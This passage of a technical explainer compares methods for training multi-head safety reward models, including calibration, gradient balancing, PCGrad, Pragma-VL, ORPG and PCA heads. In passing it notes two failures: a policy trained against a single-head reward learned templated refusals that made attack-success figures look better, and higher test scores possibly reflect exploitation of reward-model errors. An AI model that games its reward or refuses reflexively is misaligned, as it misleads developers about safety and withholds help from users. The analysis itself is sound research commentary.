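In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) used a design that looks much more like a reward model. Their network, DiverseNO, predicts solutions to physical equations, such as those for heat flow. It has one shared body and several output heads, all trained on the same solutions. The researchers use disagreement between the heads to estimate uncertainty. On equations outside the training range, these estimates tracked the network's actual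 errors 2 to 70 times better than those of other methods that need little compute, on a measure where zero is best.

The penalty in DiverseNO rewards the squared distance between heads' weights. For two heads of norm 1 at an angle θ, this is 2 − 2 cos θ, which keeps growing past a right angle until the heads point in opposite directions. Choosing the penalty's strength by error on familiar equations would have selected no penalty at all, as in the polite-leak example. The team instead accepted a higher error and used the strongest penalty that kept it within 10% of its best value, a limit they describe as arbitrary.

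The results are weaker in reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among the members correlated with the size of the error at 0.36 at most. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

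*RewardUQ* tested four methods on newer models. One puts several small heads on a frozen backbone and keeps them diverse by holding each near its random starting weights, with no penalty on angles. No method was best throughout, and the backbone's size and earlier training made the most difference. On the two backbones whose calibration the paper examines in detail, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. For calibration within one head, the backbone probably deserves attention before the diversity of the heads.

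None of these experiments shows that privacy and toxicity heads should differ more. In an ensemble, every head estimates the same quantity, so any disagreement between heads is error, and averaging removes more of it when the errors are unrelated. If each of K heads has an error variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the average is

(1 + (K − 1)c) / K

With five heads, lowering c from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts this from 0.84 to 0.36.

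Safety heads estimate different quantities. Write each score as the true grade plus an error, r_k = y_k + e_k. If the errors are unrelated to the grades, then

Cov(r_1, r_2) = Cov(y_1, y_2) + Cov(e_1, e_2)

An ensemble penalty is useful because it reduces the shared error. A penalty that makes safety heads' scores less alike can also reduce shared error, but it can instead reduce the covariance of the true grades, which the model should reproduce. Disagreement between safety heads also doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain. A low privacy score and a high toxicity score may reflect high confidence that a response is polite but leaks private information.

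### Calibrating each head after training

A developer can correct much of a head's miscalibration after training, using labelled responses that the head hasn't seen. For a head with yes-or-no labels, the usual method fits two numbers, a and b, so that

P(safe) = σ(a × r + b)

matches the labels as well as possible. For a head trained on pairs, b cancels out and only the scale remains. This version is called temperature scaling, because it divides every score difference by a constant called the temperature. If a difference of 2 predicts an 88% preference but raters agree only 73% of the time, a temperature of 2 corrects it.

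This corrects a head that is too confident or too cautious, whatever the cause. It would remove the mild overconfidence that the Frobenius penalty produced in the overlapping case. It also puts all the heads on one scale, the probability of a violation. This scale doesn't measure severity, but a developer who has severity ratings can fit an increasing curve from each head's score to the average rating, so that a score of 5 means the same severity on every head.

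None of these corrections changes how a head ranks responses, as long as a is positive. If a head has lost 10% of the variance in its label, correction doesn't restore that variance, and the head still ranks about one pair in ten wrongly.

Rescaling each head's scores separately also does not correct the predicted rate of joint failures. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the penalised heads' scores are independent, and they stay independent after rescaling. The model still predicts joint failures for 0.25% of responses when the true figure is 1.6%, even if both heads have an ECE of zero.

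Using both scores to predict each label does repair this example. The two penalised heads still span the same plane as the original ones, so each grade is an exact mixture of the scores:

y_1 = 0.949 r_1 + 0.316 r_2

and likewise for y_2 with the scores exchanged. The mixture restores the lost accuracy and the correlation together, and it also undoes the penalty completely. On real data the fit would be noisier. If 1.6% of responses fail on both dimensions, a held-out set of 1,000 contains about 16 of them, which is enough to notice a sixfold error but too few to estimate the rate precisely.

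The held-out data must also resemble the responses that the model will score. Mehrtens and colleagues fitted a new temperature for each level of corruption because one fitted on clean images may not suit corrupted ones. Similarly, the privacy head that relies on politeness is perfectly calibrated on data like its training set, so fitting a and b there changes nothing. Fitting them on labels from real use would shrink its scores to 0.54 of their size, but their correlation with the privacy grade would stay at 0.38, and the head would still rate the polite leak safer than average.

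## What else can protect the weaker heads?

A head may be weak because it has few labels, its gradients are small, or its scores vary too little to affect the total. Like most causes of dominance, these have little to do with the angle between heads, and each has a more direct remedy than an orthogonality penalty. Freezing the backbone or training a separate model for each dimension reliably stops heads from interfering with each other's training. Reweighting losses and adjusting gradients let the heads keep training a shared backbone, but nobody seems to have published a test of the gradient methods on a reward model with several safety heads.

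### More weight for rare dimensions

The simplest remedy is to multiply the weak head's loss by a constant. In ArmoRM's data, the safety head has about an eighth as many labels as each UltraFeedback head. If the backbone were trainable, a loss weight of 8 would make up for this. Drawing safety examples eight times as often would have the same effect on average.

A loss weight of 8 multiplies the noise from each safety label as well as the signal. In a batch of 1,000 examples with 51 safety labels, this makes their total gradient about 2.8 times as noisy as one from 410 different labels. Oversampling avoids this within a batch, but the backbone trains on each safety example eight times as often and may memorise it. If the backbone is frozen, a loss weight has no benefit, because it doesn't change which head parameters minimise that head's loss.

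RAKSHAK, a classifier of toxic chat messages, gives double weight to two rare classes, threats and extremism. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, trained it on messages from the online game World of Tanks. Of 42,959 messages, only 60 were threats and 24 were extremist. They added toxic comments from another dataset and 100 synthetic extremist messages, which raised the counts to 538 and 124 out of 59,284.

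RAKSHAK's main head assigns each message to one of six classes. Two extra heads each give a yes-or-no answer for one rare class, and the team discards them after training, as ODIN does with its length head. The loss is

L = L_main + 0.3 L_contrast + 2 (L_threats + L_extremism)

where L_contrast pulls together the hidden vectors of messages from the same class. The extra heads can help only by improving the backbone.

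Karki and colleagues report macro F1, which counts every class equally. A simpler classifier scored 0.525, and adding the toxic comments raised this to 0.551. RAKSHAK scored 0.588 with the same data. But RAKSHAK also added the extra heads, the contrastive loss and explanations written by a larger model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the double weight. Karki and colleagues also don't report separate F1 scores for threats or extremism.

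The double weight will probably have a modest effect. With batches of 32, an extremist message appears in only about one batch in 15. The weight also applies to messages that aren't extremist, so the extremism head still learns from nearly 480 times as many negative examples as positive ones. A larger weight could harm the other heads, as it did in SMORM.

### Balancing gradient sizes

A fixed loss weight can become unsuitable as some heads learn faster than others. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) proposed adjusting the weights during training so that the heads' gradients have similar sizes. In the earlier example, the toxicity head's gradient had size 4 and the privacy head's had size 0.2. If the loss weights must add up to 2, weights of 0.095 and 1.905 give both gradients a size of 0.38.

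GradNorm is also meant to make the heads learn at a similar pace. If a head's loss has fallen proportionally less than the others' since the start of training, the method sets a larger target for that head's gradient. The constant α controls the strength of this adjustment. Chen and colleagues report that GradNorm matched or beat an exhaustive search over fixed weights on several kinds of network.

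GradNorm's adjustment for pace could backfire when safety labels are unreliable. If raters often disagree about privacy, the privacy head's loss will stay high however well the head learns. GradNorm would respond as if the head were learning slowly and increase its weight, which would add noise to the backbone's training.

The method needs a separate gradient for each head. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of computer vision methods, notes that this takes an extra backward pass through each task's own layers, but that measuring gradients for only some of the shared parameters saves computation. With linear heads, measuring the gradients at the hidden vector avoids the extra pass.

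### Removing conflicting components

Gradients of equal size can still point in opposing directions. PCGrad, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. As *AMPED* (2025) describes the procedure, it goes through the pairs of gradients in random order. If the dot product of a pair is negative, it replaces g_2 with

g_2′ = g_2 − (g_1 · g_2 / ‖g_1‖²) g_1

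The gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) conflict because their dot product is negative, −0.5. Removing the conflict from the second gives (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first. Removing the conflict from the first, using the original second gradient, gives (0.8, 0.4). The update uses the sum of these two results, (0.8, 1.4), instead of the sum of the original gradients, (0.5, 1).

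In this example, a small step along the plain sum would have lowered both losses anyway. A head's loss rises only when the opposing part of the other head's gradient is longer than the head's own gradient. This happened in the earlier example, where the gradients were (−4, 0) for toxicity and (0.12, 0.16) for privacy. The table shows the heads' errors after one step.

| Update | Toxicity error | Privacy error |
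|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Plain sum | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| PCGrad | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| PCGrad with equalised gradients, same step length | 0.70 | 0.13 |

PCGrad stops the toxicity head from harming the privacy head, but toxicity still dominates the update. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper about networks that solve physics equations, shows that PCGrad's result depends on the square of the relative gradient sizes. Here the toxicity gradient is 20 times as large as the privacy gradient, so for a very small step the toxicity loss falls 400 times as fast. The last row shows the paper's remedy, which is to scale the adjusted gradients to the same length before adding them.

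PCGrad works on the backbone's parameters, so it can remove gradient conflicts in earlier layers that orthogonal heads leave in place. But it protects each head only when the update steps are very small. *MCPDisCo* (2026) cautions that removing conflicts does not guarantee steady improvement in real training or compatible gradients later on.

How much this matters depends on how often gradients conflict, which varies a lot. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains one language model to find the relevant parts of a database and write queries. Without PCGrad, the gradients for these two jobs conflicted frequently throughout training, and adding them directly could make the model worse at both. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the frequency and strength of conflicts differed greatly between parts of a network, so it removes conflicts within each part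 separately. Both papers concern models that generate text, not reward models.

PCGrad can take a lot of memory and compute on a large backbone because it needs a full gradient for every head. One gradient for 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Ten heads would need 160 gigabytes and ten backward passes per batch. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes PCGrad's overhead as low compared with methods such as CAGrad, which solves an optimisation problem to combine the gradients.

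### Pragma-VL's three reward designs

Developers can also train a network to combine the heads' scores. *Pragma-VL* compares three designs on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone for text and images. GPT-4o graded each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For each prompt, it also chose how to divide the weight between the two, from all on helpfulness to all on harmlessness. The weighted sum is the response's overall grade.

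- The single-head design predicts only the overall grade.
- The sequential design trains the backbone with a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head, then freezes all three. A small network then learns to turn the two scores into an overall score.
- The parallel design, which the team recommends, trains the backbone and three heads together. The third head predicts the overall grade directly from the backbone's features.

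On pairs whose grades differed by at least 4 points, the overall score ranked 81.4% correctly in the single-head design, 86.8% in the sequential design and 98.7% in the parallel design. The harmlessness heads in the sequential and parallel designs each ranked 98.2% correctly, so the sequential design's weakness on these clear-cut pairs was in combining the scores.

The team then used each reward model to train a vision-language model with GRPO. The first two result columns show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on SPA-VL, excluding ties. The third shows the share of attacks on MM-SafetyBench that succeeded, and the last shows the share of safe answers on SIUO, where a harmless text and image become risky together.

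| Reward design | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Successful attacks | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| Single head | 8.0% | 29.1% | 37.3% | 41.9% |
| Sequential | 38.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% | 39.2% |
| Parallel, no preparation | 67.6% | 53.0% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| Parallel, with preparation | 87.2% | 87.9% | 31.7% | 63.5% |

The single-head model's templated refusals lowered the number of successful attacks, so a developer who measured only attacks would have thought the training had worked.

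The paper's comparison uses the last row of the table for the parallel design. But those figures are identical to the results for the full Pragma-VL method, which first trains the model to recognise risky images. The paper doesn't say whether the models in the other two designs had this training. If they didn't, the fourth row, from a different experiment in the paper, is the fairer comparison. With that row, the parallel design's lead over the sequential one in harmlessness wins shrinks from 40 points to 5, though its lead in safe answers is still 21 points.

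The sequential design also has a handicap unrelated to freezing, because its combining network receives two scores but not the prompt. A response with grades of 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness should get an overall grade of 2 if all the weight is on helpfulness and −2 if it is all on harmlessness, but the network must give the same grade in both cases. ArmoRM's gating network avoids this problem by reading the prompt. In addition, the sequential backbone learned only from individual grades, while the parallel backbone also learned from preference pairs.

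*Pragma-VL* offers a proof that the parallel design has lower error, but the proof doesn't apply to the sequential design in the experiment. The proof assumes that the second stage of training moves the shared parameters away from their best values for helpfulness and harmlessness, but *Pragma-VL* froze those parameters during that stage of the experiment.

### Freezing the backbone or training separate models

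Training heads on a frozen backbone can take little computation. For *IntelliAsk*, experts judged 572 pairs of research papers and review questions, marking whether each question took effort, cited evidence and was grounded in the paper. *IntelliAsk* trained a head for each quality on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model in less than 30 minutes on one GPU. Training the parallel Pragma-VL reward model took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, though it used a different backbone and far more data.

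The frozen model averaged 72% accuracy across the three qualities, and a version with a trainable backbone averaged 73%. With so few examples, that difference could easily be due to chance. The type of head mattered more. On the frozen backbone, small feed-forward heads averaged 65%, 7 points below the transformer heads.

Freezing the backbone probably hurts performance more when labels are plentiful, as it did in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. A rare safety dimension has few labels, so it may lose little from freezing if the backbone already represents it. Freezing also lets developers add or retrain one head without retesting the others, because the others' scores can't change.

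Separate models protect each dimension just as well, and each can learn its own features. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two 7-billion-parameter models, one to score helpfulness and one to score harm. But every added dimension requires another model, and a model for a rare dimension would have to learn from its own few labels, without the kind of benefit that SMORM's heads got from each other.

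Neither approach prevents one score from dominating the total, so developers still need to rescale the scores. They can also use a method such as ENCORE's weighting or the log-sigmoid transformation.

### ORPG: combining gradients instead of scores

Fang and colleagues use each of the two scores to calculate a separate gradient for the language model being trained, then combine the gradients instead of adding the scores. They use PCGrad when the gradients conflict. Their main addition applies when the gradients are compatible but one is much larger.

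Write n_1 and n_2 for the sizes of the gradients and u_1 and u_2 for their directions. The plain sum is n_1 u_1 + n_2 u_2. ORPG calculates a second direction from the square roots of the sizes:

v = √n_1 u_1 + √n_2 u_2

It scales v to the length of the plain sum and mixes the two, giving v a share equal to a quarter of the cosine between the gradients. It then rescales the result to the length of the plain sum. The correction is mild. If one gradient is 20 times as large as the other and their cosine is 0.5, v gets a share of 12.5%, and the ratio between the gradients' contributions falls from 20 to about 14.

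The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps and tested it on three sets of prompts. Higher scores are better. The first two methods in the table combine the rewards before calculating a gradient.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, PCGrad only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
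| Separate gradients, size correction only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG, both | 5.589 | 6.904 |

PCGrad made almost no difference by itself, because the gradients never conflicted in those runs or in the runs with a plain sum. Without conflicts to remove, PCGrad is identical to a plain sum, so the small differences between their scores must be chance. Correcting the gradients' sizes produced most of the gain, and in the runs that used this correction, conflicts appeared only late in training. The gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore need not conflict, even when the two goals are hard to combine in a single reward model.

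These results have two weaknesses. The same two models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so higher scores could partly reflect responses that exploit those models' errors. The variation between runs is also surprisingly small. On 512 test prompts with one sampled response each, ORPG's average helpfulness score had a standard deviation of 0.002 across three training runs. A standard deviation that small would be typical only if scores for the same prompt differed between runs by just 0.05 or so, which is hard to explain if the runs were independent.

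The gain was also much smaller on another task. When the team trained a model to give correct but short answers to maths problems, removing the size correction lowered accuracy only from 66.7% to 66.2%. ORPG needs a full gradient for each reward, and the team has specified and tested a complete rule for only two rewards.

*MARBLE* (2026) balances gradients from several reward models while training an image generator. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the language model itself a separate output head for each objective, and the five-head version improved on the original model in all five dimensions. Such methods can keep a strong reward from outweighing a weak one, but they can't correct an incorrect privacy score.

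### Orthogonal directions without labels

Decomposed reward models produce orthogonal heads without a penalty or any labels for separate dimensions. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, started with about 550,000 preference pairs and a fixed backbone. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's hidden vector from the preferred response's:

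z = h_winner − h_loser

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. Each direction becomes one head's weight vector. The heads' score differences are also uncorrelated over the pairs used for the analysis, which an orthogonality penalty doesn't ensure.

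These directions may not match named safety dimensions. Suppose the backbone stores privacy and toxicity on two perpendicular axes, and the differences between responses have a variance of 1 on each axis and a correlation of 0.6. PCA then mixes the two dimensions, even though the backbone stores them separately. The first component is (1, 1)/√2, which measures whether a response is better on both, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, which measures whether it is better on privacy than on toxicity. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, so a developer has to use preference data to decide which end is better.

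Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 components on RewardBench and on five qualities from another benchmark. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, the first component ranked 88.6% of safety pairs correctly, compared with 86.8% for an ordinary single head. But it was also the best component for chat, reasoning and scientific rigour, so it seems to measure general quality. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, the best component for safety scored 74.5%, below the single head's 75.9%.

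Some components did much better on narrower qualities. On the Gemma backbone, one component ranked 96.4% of humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the single head, and also tied for best at user-friendliness. The team picked the best of 100 components using the test results, which inflates the figures somewhat, but not enough to explain a 27-point gap. Safety was one broad category, so the test can't show whether any component separates privacy from toxicity.

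The paper's mathematical argument for linking PCA to preference learning has an error. It approximates the Bradley-Terry gradient for small score differences, using 1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ + cx, and concludes that the best weight vector is a principal component. But c is −¼, and the argument also assumes that the differences z average to zero. Under these conditions, the only solution is a weight vector of zero. A linear head learns its direction from the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, and subtracting that average removes the signal.

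The method needs little computation beyond running the backbone once over the data, so it is useful for exploring what the backbone represents. It can't give a privacy head information that ordinary training would miss, because any linear head on the same backbone is a weighted sum of the full set of components. A developer still needs privacy labels to get a privacy score.

### Which remedy fits which problem

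| Remedy | Dominance it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weights or oversampling | Of the backbone, by heads with more labels or larger losses | Noisier updates or repeated examples |
| Gradient balancing | Of the backbone, by heads with larger gradients | Can amplify unreliable labels |
| Conflict removal | Of the backbone, when gradients oppose each other | Needs a full gradient per head and leaves sizes unequal |
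| Frozen backbone | Of the backbone, from any cause | Heads can't improve the features |
| Separate models | Of the backbone, from any cause | One model and one pass per dimension |
| Learned combination of scores | Of the combined score | Needs overall labels, and the prompt if priorities vary |
| ORPG | Of the language model's training, by one reward | Needs a full gradient per reward; tested with only two |
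| Principal components | Neither kind directly | Directions may not match safety dimensions |
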